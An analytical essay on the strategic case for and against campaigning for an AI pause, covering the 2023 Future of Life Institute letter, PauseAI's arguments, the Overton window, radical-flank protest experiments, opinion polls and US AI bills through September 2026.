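# Calling for an AI pause as political strategy

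## Why call for a pause that is unlikely to happen

An AI pause is a temporary or conditional halt to the development of AI systems beyond some level of capability. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made the demand widely known by calling on AI companies to stop training their largest models for at least six months. No such pause followed. Protest groups and researchers have kept calling for a pause, often a longer and stricter one. Some of them think they are unlikely to get it, but they expect the demand to change what politicians can support and to bring together people who will push for AI regulation of any kind. Their critics, many of whom also think advanced AI is dangerous, reply that an unrealistic demand uses up goodwill, provokes opponents, or leaves the large companies to shape whatever rules pass instead.

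Whether it is wise to call for a pause is a separate question from whether a pause would be good if governments imposed one. Someone may think a global halt is the best policy available and still think it foolish to campaign for one. People also sometimes support the call without favoring the pause it describes. Later in 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all took the danger seriously. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the organizers could not find one participant to defend a plain six-month halt, although many had signed the letter calling for one. The letter was a compromise between several positions, and they had signed to show support for one or another of them.

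Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who helped lead the effort as the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023) in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said the main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

### What campaigners mean by a pause

The more than 31,000 people who signed the 2023 letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. In the same letter, the signatories also called for measures that were more likely to be adopted and that now count as moderate because they stop short of a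 pause, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, audits, and liability for harm.

A conditional pause begins or ends when a stated condition is met. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical" version, which would start just before dangerous AI arrives, when safety researchers have the most advanced models to study. It would last no longer than the lead over less careful rivals, so if China were two years behind, the West would stop for slightly under two years. But people may not know when dangerous AI is about to arrive or how long the lead is. A "regulatory" version would last until governments had set up an agency able to vet new models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration vets drugs. PauseAI, an international protest and lobbying group, asks for a halt to advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty.

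In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. More than 130,000 people have signed it. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and strong public support for it. Like the 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause, the statement leaves present-day AI products alone, but it replaces the fixed time limit with conditions that developers might never meet.

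A data-center moratorium would slow AI indirectly by halting construction of large computing facilities. People who dislike the buildings can support it without holding any view about superintelligence, so support for a moratorium is a poor measure of support for a pause. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and founder of the group Evitable, stresses this distinction in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026). He argues that American voters want a pause on AI itself and that an effective halt has to target chips.

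Pacing, by contrast, means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping development. Campaigners shift from calling for a pause to calling for pacing. In September 2023 Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director and an organizer of the letter, said Britain's coming AI summit was the best hope for "slowing down" development. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) noted the quiet change from the original goal of a six-month pause.

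### The Overton window

The strategic case usually relies on the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can back without losing public support. Joseph Overton devised the concept in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he needed to explain to potential donors how an organization that neither fights elections nor votes on bills could influence policy.

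Overton ranked the possible policies on an issue from most government intervention to least. Politicians who want re-election can safely support only the policies within one stretch of that range. Overton's colleague Joseph Lehman demonstrated this for Michigan Capitol Confidential with a plastic window that slid over a legal pad numbered from 0 to 100. If the window covered 30 to 60, anyone who wanted a 20 percent tax rate would first have to move the window.

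Politicians usually don't move the Overton window. Lehman (2009), by then president of the Mackinac Center, corrected the broadcaster Glenn Beck on this point, calling a politician who shifts the window alone "a rare and special case". Social change comes first, then political change, then legislation. The center describes politicians as "more followers than they are leaders". Russell (2006), in the center's first article on the idea for general readers, reports Overton's conclusion that a think tank should work on the political climate and not concentrate on lobbying for particular policies. Overton's favorite example was schooling in Michigan, where charter schools went from unmentionable in the 1980s to well established about two decades later.

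This supports taking the case for a pause to the public before legislators, and it makes the idea's current unpopularity among politicians a weak reason for campaigners to stay quiet. But Russell and Lehman describe persuading people to accept a policy that the advocate wants. Neither recommends asking for more than one expects to get so that something milder will pass, which is what many people now mean by "moving the Overton window". Lehman also concedes, in The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, that locating the edges of the window takes judgment and that crises can shift it, as COVID-19 did almost overnight. A campaign that takes credit for a shift therefore needs separate evidence that it helped cause it.

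### Four mechanisms

Advocates tend to run together four ways in which a pause demand might do good.

Repetition makes an idea familiar. Holly Elmore, who organizes the American group PauseAI US, makes a similar argument in a later essay, *Overton window shift amnesia*. Elmore suggests that people judge what is acceptable by the culture around them, and that when the culture changes, they forget they ever thought otherwise. The essay's example is same-sex marriage, which almost none of the older people Elmore knew supported in 2000. If a pause campaign works this way, support for a pause itself should rise.

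A radical demand may also make moderate ones look reasonable. This is one form of the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing. Calls for a pause could increase support for audits or licensing even if support for a pause stayed flat. But voters who come to see licensing as the first step toward a ban may turn against both. Only experiments and surveys can show which reaction is more common.

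Public statements show people that others share their view. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that people keep a good deal of worry about AI private because they assume it is unpopular. Each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next, in what they call a preference cascade. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, used to work in quantitative finance and compares politicians to fund managers, who keep their clients when they lose money along with the whole market but not when they lose it alone. Tegmark made a similar point when he said that people feared being labelled "Luddite scaremongers". A preference cascade requires people to be worried about AI already, not to change their minds, and a milder demand might bring that worry into the open just as well.

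The last mechanism is recruitment. According to da Rui and Fournes, a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". They say it needs one demand, whose supporters can later back any serious safety law. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* treats protests partly as a way to find members and win press coverage, and it expects volunteers to lobby politicians themselves. The group's leaders say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a Brussels conference but asked for more public support. Their account is decent evidence that some politicians want a constituency to point to, but it doesn't show that PauseAI can supply one. The group is still small. By its own account, it has spent under $600,000 in three years, works in more than 15 countries, and drew 300 people to its largest protest.

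These mechanisms can conflict. Contrast works only while a pause seems extreme, but familiarity works by making it seem ordinary. A group that wants to recruit widely also has to avoid looking radical. Da Rui and Fournes use the strategist Bill Moyer's four movement roles to cast PauseAI as the organizer of concerned citizens, leaving the role of rebel to others. PauseAI thus declines the role that the contrast argument would give it, though the public may still assign it that role.

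### Elmore's case for going to the public

Elmore set out the argument for public campaigning in the 2023 debate. Other campaigners still defer to it, including the PauseAI volunteer who wrote *Explaining the Joke*.

The case for calling for a pause starts from a lack of public organizing. People who worried about AI risk had worked almost entirely on the inside, as researchers, advisers to officials or employees of AI companies. That made sense while outsiders saw the subject as science fiction. After the release of ChatGPT, the public was ready to listen and polls found majority support for a pause, but hardly anyone was organizing the supporters.

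Elmore also argued that advocacy has changed policy before, citing the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and Prohibition. Public support would give legislators a counterweight to industry lobbying. It would also strengthen the insiders. Elmore came from animal advocacy, where meat producers have more reason to make welfare commitments to a polite group if a more aggressive one may otherwise break into their farms and film the animals. Under similar pressure, AI companies might want to work with outside evaluators they would otherwise avoid.

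Elmore thought the call for a pause was short and hard to misread, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. A pause would also shift the burden of proof from critics, who now have to show that a system is dangerous, to companies, which would have to show that it was safe before building it. Legislatures could work out the details. Even if the demand failed, it would help, since people who had heard the case for stopping would find licensing and monitoring less extreme. Elmore also sincerely believed that a global, indefinite pause would be the best outcome.

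The historical step is the weakest in the argument. Elmore chose campaigns that won, so the examples don't show how often such campaigns succeed. Prohibition is also an awkward example, because Lehman uses it to illustrate a law whose social movement was too weak to sustain it.

Elmore named polarization, the sorting of opinion on an issue along party lines, as the biggest danger. Elmore warned that if Donald Trump adopted the slogan, his opponents might start to favor faster AI development just to oppose him. Elmore replied that AI would become a partisan issue anyway and that a broad coalition offers some protection. That may be right, but a campaign could still make the split happen sooner. Elmore also feared that safety advocates who depend on AI companies for access or salaries would end up serving those companies. A related worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its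 own regulation to serve its interests. Critics of the pause demand have raised that worry about the campaigners themselves.

*Explaining the Joke* also considers the objections that asking now uses up political capital better saved for later, that nothing will happen before a major AI accident, and that early alarm discredits later warnings. The volunteer replies that the response to an accident will depend on which ideas are already available to people, and that AI will be harder to restrain once the economy relies on it, as happened with fossil fuels. The essay also offers a thought experiment about an enforced international pause of five minutes. The pause would achieve nothing in itself, but it could happen only in a world with a treaty, working inspections and an informed public, and that world would be far better placed to handle AI. Working toward a pause would therefore be worthwhile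 whatever its length. This is a good argument for the value of a campaign that succeeds, but it doesn't show the value of one that falls short. A half-finished treaty may be worth much less than half as much as a complete one, and a failed campaign might leave behind no treaty, inspections or informed public.

About three years after making the original case, Elmore declared that the idea of a pause was "zooming through the Overton window". Elmore cited Americans ranking AI danger above abortion and guns as an issue, former senator Mitt Romney calling extinction risk the most urgent national priority, and the White House using export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable model, which Elmore counted as a partial pause. If those reports are right, opinion has moved a long way since AI safety experts in Berkeley told Elmore that a pause was all but impossible. They do not show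 that campaigners moved it. AI itself changed enormously over the same years, and on Lehman's account we should expect that alone to shift opinion. One of Elmore's premises has held up better. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple sum shows where the disagreement lies:

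Value of advocacy = (change in chance of a pause × its benefit) + (change in chance of moderate measures × their benefit)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause would be worth 100 units and a package of moderate measures 20. A campaign that raises the chance of a pause by a tenth of a percentage point adds 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 units of expected value. If it also raises the chance of moderate measures by two points, it adds another 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, for a total of +0.5. If it lowers that chance by two points instead, the total is −0.3, and a drop of just half a point would cancel the direct gain. Whether the campaign does more good than harm in this example therefore depends on how it affects moderate measures, and nobody can settle whether it helps or hurts them by reasoning about how good a pause would be.

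Campaigners could fairly dispute the inputs. Someone who values a pause at more than 400 units, because only a pause would prevent extinction, can accept the two-point loss and still expect a net gain. Da Rui and Fournes expect the opportunity to come suddenly, after some shocking event, and think only an organized movement will be able to use it. If such an event has a one-in-ten chance of happening, and the movement would then raise the chance of a pause by five points, the direct term becomes 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5, which outweighs the same loss.

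The benefit of a pause can also be negative. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose expected a pause to push research into secret labs and less careful countries. She also expected it to end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because chips would keep improving while developers waited. Matthew Barnett feared that a temporary halt would drag on indefinitely. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers Barnett's worry close to crazy and thinks stopping too little is by far the greater danger. If someone who agrees with Belrose puts the benefit at −100, the direct term in the original example becomes −0.1, and the total is +0.3 or −0.5. Even a person who dreads a pause could therefore have reason to welcome the campaign for one, provided that the campaign never succeeds and that it makes the moderate measures more likely.

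## Experiments and surveys on radical demands and public support

Whether a pause campaign makes moderate measures more or less likely depends partly on how the public reacts to it. Researchers have run experiments on similar reactions to the animal rights and climate movements. Some results support the idea that radicals make moderates look reasonable, but they come mostly from studies of radical tactics, such as blocking roads or damaging property. Pause groups mostly combine a radical demand with lawful protest.

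### Radical demands and radical tactics

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the effects of demands and tactics separately in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about an activist group and then about a second, moderate one. The researchers randomly varied the first group's demand and tactics but gave everyone the same description of the moderate group, so any difference in how people rated the moderates came from what they had read about the first group.

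The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. The first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its members either held peaceful demonstrations and teach-ins or blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and some advocated violence against farmers. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

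Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale in the animal experiment, and from 69.31 to 73.15 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both effects are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A radical demand had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. The averages for each combination were:

| What the first group did | Support for moderates, animal rights (7-point scale) | Support for moderates, climate (100-point scale) |
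|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, mild tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical demand, mild tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

PauseAI is closest to the third row. The moderates did slightly better there than in the first row, by 0.22 points in one experiment and 1.75 in the other, but differences that small could easily be chance. Campaigners therefore can't cite these experiments as evidence that a radical demand helps moderates, although with only about 280 and 410 people per condition, the experiments could have missed a small benefit.

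In the experiment on animal activism, the radical demand cut support for the group that made it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. A pause group might lose much less support, because ending meat-eating is probably far less popular than slowing AI down. But moderates also benefit less from the contrast with a less shocking demand.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more than demands because outsiders trust what a group does more than what it says it wants. They also point out that their design favored a contrast effect, since people read about the two groups in quick succession and no opponent tried to persuade them that the groups were the same. Radical tactics increased support for the moderate organization but did not change people's support for climate policies or their willingness to eat less meat. Similarly, people might think better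 of a moderate AI safety group without becoming more supportive of a licensing bill it proposes.

### Just Stop Oil

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil, which wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects, spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London. The research group Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and surveyed a nationally representative sample just before and after the blockade. Among the 1,415 people who answered both times, support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. The study was published in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). Simpson also led the 2022 experiments, so the two research teams overlap.

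The survey had no control group, so it can't show how opinion would have changed without the blockade. The UN climate summit COP27 opened the day before the protests began and was still going on when most people answered the second survey. News from the summit could have raised support for any climate group. Respondents had also recently answered questions about both organizations in the first survey, which may have sharpened the contrast they saw between the two.

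To get around this, the researchers compared individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. That is better evidence than the overall rise, although the summit could still explain the link, because people who follow climate news would have noticed both it and the blockade. The implied effect is also very small. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so awareness would account for about 0.02 points, or a third, of the 0.06-point average rise in support.

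Awareness of Just Stop Oil had a slightly negative association with support for climate policies, but it was not statistically significant. There was weak evidence that people who already disliked moderate climate groups became more opposed to climate policies, while sympathizers became more supportive.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found no sign that the group's three-year campaign changed what people in Britain thought about climate change or about licensing oil and gas projects. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy. Newspapers wrote mostly about disruption and crime. But the number of British newspaper articles mentioning oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, just after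 a surge in coverage of the group. Berglund and colleagues think the protests helped put licences on the agenda, though the timing alone can't prove it.

PauseAI has an advantage here because its name is also its demand. But it is hard to get this kind of coverage with lawful protest. In April 2023, climate activists held a march in London at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, but Just Stop Oil's small disruptions got more press that month.

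### When radicals cost a movement support

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six other experiments, on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion. Extreme protest reduced support for the movement in all six and for its central cause in five. Feinberg and Willer also co-wrote the 2022 study, and the two sets of findings are compatible, because radicals can make themselves unpopular while making a more moderate group look better. The effect on support for moderate measures depends on whether the radicals' unpopularity spreads to them.

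*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports the largest of these experiments, in which a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transportation or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The researchers found no sign that a moderate group benefited from the extreme actions.

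Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues that gave a more hopeful result. Protesters who blockaded and spray-painted buildings lost support among 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. But in the British experiment, the same protests made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it. In a German survey experiment, Joly likewise found that the public disliked obstructive protest, but that such protest did not significantly affect support for the activists' goals. The French result deserves the most weight on whether radical protest reduces support for policies, because the sample was much larger and the researchers asked about particular policies.

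Violence doesn't always hurt moderates either. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read invented news stories in which one group in a movement stayed peaceful while another injured a guard or rioted. The peaceful group gained support in a British study about campus food. In an American study about fracking, the peaceful group's gain was not significant, and the violent group lost support by comparison, according to Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*. In a 2025 review of this research, summarized in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, Chamberlain and Madsen conclude that radical flanks can help or hurt moderates and that harm is more likely when the radicals use violence.

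Whether a radical flank helps moderates may depend on how the moderates respond to it. *They're going too far* reports an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people in which a radical flank raised support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. If the same holds for radical demands, moderate AI safety groups would gain most from a pause campaign by publicly disagreeing with it. That would be awkward for campaigners who also want those groups in their coalition.

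None of these flank experiments was about AI, so predicting the effect of a pause campaign from them requires extrapolating from other movements. Researchers could easily test the effect directly by describing a peaceful group that demands either a pause or outside audits, and then measuring participants' support for a licensing law. Some participants should also hear an opponent claim that licensing is the first step toward a ban. Even if the pause demand raised support for the law, this would help only if there were a moderate wing to benefit, and some critics argue that AI safety has none in Congress.

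### Letter signatories and a Harvard audience

The evidence on AI itself concerns whom the message attracts and whether it persuades them. In spring 2023, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter for *Why They're Worried* (2023). They got 37 replies and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Some wanted to alert regulators or the public. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued it as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the market.

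Most did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears and worried more about misinformation, fraud, job losses or the concentration of power. This fits the recruitment argument, since one demand brought together people who disagreed about why it mattered. However, the sample is small, and after watching the labs carry on for several weeks, people may have remembered being more skeptical than they had been.

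*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department raised counterarguments. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys before and after the talk. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent.

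That jump looks larger than it was because people chose from broad ranges. The average rose by about six points, and 61 percent of people didn't change their answer. Newcomers' estimates shifted most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The audience was self-selected, and its median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a similar 2023 survey. The audience survey had no control group, and people answered right after hearing the speaker, so the change may have been partly politeness and may not have lasted. It also had no question about a pause or any other policy. Still, the results suggest that the argument can persuade interested newcomers, at least briefly.

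Kestin and Soares also did not ask about present harms, so their survey can't show whether talk of extinction reduces concern about those harms. Messages about present harms can change opinion too. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko in which framing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

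Analyzing a representative 2023 US survey, Bullock and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both slowing its development and banning some advanced systems. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support both, while those who trusted AI companies were less supportive of restrictions. This is mildly encouraging for pause campaigners, because it suggests that the same worry leads people toward both mild and strict rules. But the survey measured opinion at only one time, so it can't show what happens to support for mild rules when someone campaigns for strict ones.

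### What the polls ask

Americans in both parties think AI is moving too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October on an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives nearly the same "too fast" figure for February, 63 percent, but only 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 16 percent were not sure.

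These questions are about speed, so someone who answers "too fast" might want a pause, a slower pace, or just stricter rules for products already on sale. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, but supporters of audits and supporters of a superintelligence ban could both agree with that.

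Party differences are small. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted from late May to June 1, 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents said AI was advancing too quickly. The AP-NORC poll also found concern in both parties, even though President Trump has argued against slowing down for fear of losing ground to China. Few people in that poll thought either party was better at handling AI. The polarization that Elmore feared had not yet appeared in public views on the speed of AI.

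Public concern about AI has changed less than claims of a fast-moving Overton window suggest. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. In June 2025, 50 percent were more concerned than excited. A year later the figure was 52 percent, a change within the margin of error, even though AI systems had improved greatly. Politicians may have become more willing to talk about a pause over that year, but about half the public was already worried when it began.

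People can also support a pause in a poll without giving anything up. A politician needs to know how many people would change their vote over the issue. Suppose that 60 percent of voters favor a pause and 30 percent oppose it, but only 2 percent would switch their vote to get one while 3 percent would switch to prevent one. A politician who backed the pause would then lose more votes than they gained, even though most voters favor it. The AP-NORC poll doesn't show how many people would switch, because respondents rated each priority separately and most also called economic growth highly important. A ranking of issues, like the one Elmore cited, comes closer to measuring how much voters care.

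Weakly held opinions can also change quickly once parties take sides. In May 2023 more Britons supported than opposed Just Stop Oil's demand for a ban on new oil and gas licences. The Conservative government then defended new licences as a matter of energy security, and a minister called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". By July more people opposed the ban than supported it, and the largest shift was among Conservative voters. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments caused the shift, since so few people knew what the protesters wanted. By February 2025 supporters of the ban outnumbered opponents again.

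## Bills, coalitions and backlash, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's letter, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) warned in *By Pausing AI, We’d Only Be Hurting Ourselves* that a slowdown "would politicize AI development". He expected that merely announcing a voluntary pause would attract regulators and perhaps congressional investigations, that politicians would then polarize the issue, and that the delay might never end. No slowdown happened, so his prediction remains untested. But Congress took up AI anyway, and by September 2026 its leaders were partly divided along party lines over whether to regulate it.

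SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered only very large or costly AI models. It would have required their developers to publish safety protocols, undergo yearly outside audits, protect whistleblowers and keep the ability to shut a model down. Leading AI companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Some advocates concluded that moderation had gained them nothing and that they might as well demand a pause.

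One veto shows that a moderate bill can lose, but not that a more radical demand would have helped it. Newsom's later actions also complicate the story. In September 2026 he signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Associated Press in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). By then he was a possible presidential candidate and AI was a national issue.

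### The data-center moratorium

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to halt the construction and expansion of data centers across the United States. Sanders's office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Ocasio-Cortez's office explained in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the halt would last until Congress passed a comprehensive law on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects. Companies could still train models in the data centers they already had.

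Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea of a moratorium on AI data centers, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. By May, the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill had gained little support in Congress and had exposed divisions within the parties, Deseret News (2026) reported.

About a week after the announcement, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose the pause movement. Leicht first argues that a pause appeals to the populist left and right, but most federal laws need 60 votes in the Senate, and moderates distrust proposals that come from both fringes at once. As a precedent, Leicht cites a cap on credit-card interest rates, which Sanders and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley both supported without success.

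Moderates can also gain by attacking the moratorium. A senator who wants to regulate AI can most easily avoid seeming hostile to technology by condemning the most extreme proposal. Leicht thinks condemning a pause could become a routine way to reassure donors.

Leicht expects that if a moratorium passed anyway, perhaps after an accident, its supporters would drop the parts that matter most for safety. People who worry about jobs, wealth or the environment have larger constituencies than people who worry about catastrophe, so they would win most disputes over the details. The sponsors would also want a victory before the presidential primaries, and a treaty would take much longer. The likely result is a halt in the United States alone, and chips, money and researchers would then gradually move abroad. The Sanders bill tries to prevent this with export controls, but Leicht replies that supply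 chains can move and that other countries already have chips they could pool. A single country that stayed out of a treaty could become the new center of AI development.

Leicht considers that outcome worse than doing nothing because the present arrangement has advantages that might not return. A shortage of computing power limits sudden jumps in capability, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain.

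Leicht also doubts that the movement can help anyone by looking radical, because no moderates in Congress pursue the same goal by gentler means. Democrats such as Mark Warner of Virginia and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called the moratorium "idiocy" and "China First" within hours. Moderates who borrowed from the movement would probably repeat its popular warnings about jobs and leave out those about extinction. Leicht thinks a weakened pause could do harm, whereas a weak climate law still cuts some emissions.

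### Warner, Fetterman and Hawley

Both quotations are accurate. Warner was speaking at a conference on the day of the announcement, and Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026) reports his argument that a moratorium "simply means China is going to move quicker". Leicht leaves out part of Fetterman's post, which Fox News reproduced. Fetterman rejected a halt but not regulation, and wrote that the country can adopt "appropriate guardrails" and still beat China.

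Warner went further. In September he asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board that could set enforceable standards. So Congress did have a moderate wing that cared about safety, and Warner was one of its leaders, though Leicht had cited him as evidence that no such wing existed. Leicht could fairly answer that the bill is not a milder version of a pause, but it is the kind of bill that campaigners who expect to lose on the pause are hoping for. Warner's insult may not have hurt his cause, since in the Austrian climate experiment a radical flank helped a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from it.

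Hawley fits Leicht's picture less well than Sanders does. Leicht reports that Hawley expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the moratorium, but the data-center bill Hawley wrote with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require data centers to supply their own power, not stop companies from building them (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs*, 2026). In September 2025, the same two senators had introduced a bill that would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about advanced AI systems before deploying them (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). Bipartisan work on moderate measures therefore began about six months before the moratorium bill, so that bill could not have prompted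 it.

Campaigners reply to Leicht that companies fought SB 1047 even though it was mild, so moderates may gain little by staying away from the pause movement. They also argue that a pause need not be the policy that finally passes, as long as politicians treat it as a serious option. They answer his worry about a halt in one country by pointing out that PauseAI already asks for a binding treaty, but this doesn't address what Congress would pass, which is his concern.

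A better reply is that Leicht's worst case requires the campaign to nearly succeed, because a moratorium that never passes can't push AI development abroad. Campaigners who expect to lose have much less reason to worry about a badly designed pause than about their campaign's effect on bills like Warner's.

### Congress and the White House in September 2026

On September 23, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a more direct proposal, a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Its definition of superintelligence also covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then need federal approval to deploy those systems. Some violations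 could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

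That struggle matters for the strategic dispute, because radical and moderate bills were failing side by side:

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation bill, September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Require developers to submit information before deploying advanced AI | Sponsors pressing for a vote in September 2026 |
| Data-center moratorium, March 2026 | Sanders (I), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Halt construction until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law | Little traction by May |
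| AI Emergency Button Act, September 2026 | Kennedy (R) | Require developers to be able to shut their systems down | Failed to get unanimous consent |
| Superintelligence ban, September 2026 | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until rules exist | Long odds |
| AI Safety Board bill, September 2026 | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | Set enforceable standards and review new models before release | Failed to get unanimous consent |

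John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI, which is among the most modest AI safety measures. The Senate still blocked the bill, Anadolu Agency reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. The bill would require developers to let the board examine a new model at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as possible, but Ted Cruz of Texas objected and blocked the bill. Warner promised to keep pushing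 it, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026).

Cruz said that Warner's bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that Congress also had to deal with the patchwork of state AI laws, and that the country was in a race with China. In that account, he did not mention Sanders or a pause. If the campaign for a pause had damaged the debate over moderate measures, this was an obvious moment for an opponent to bring it up.

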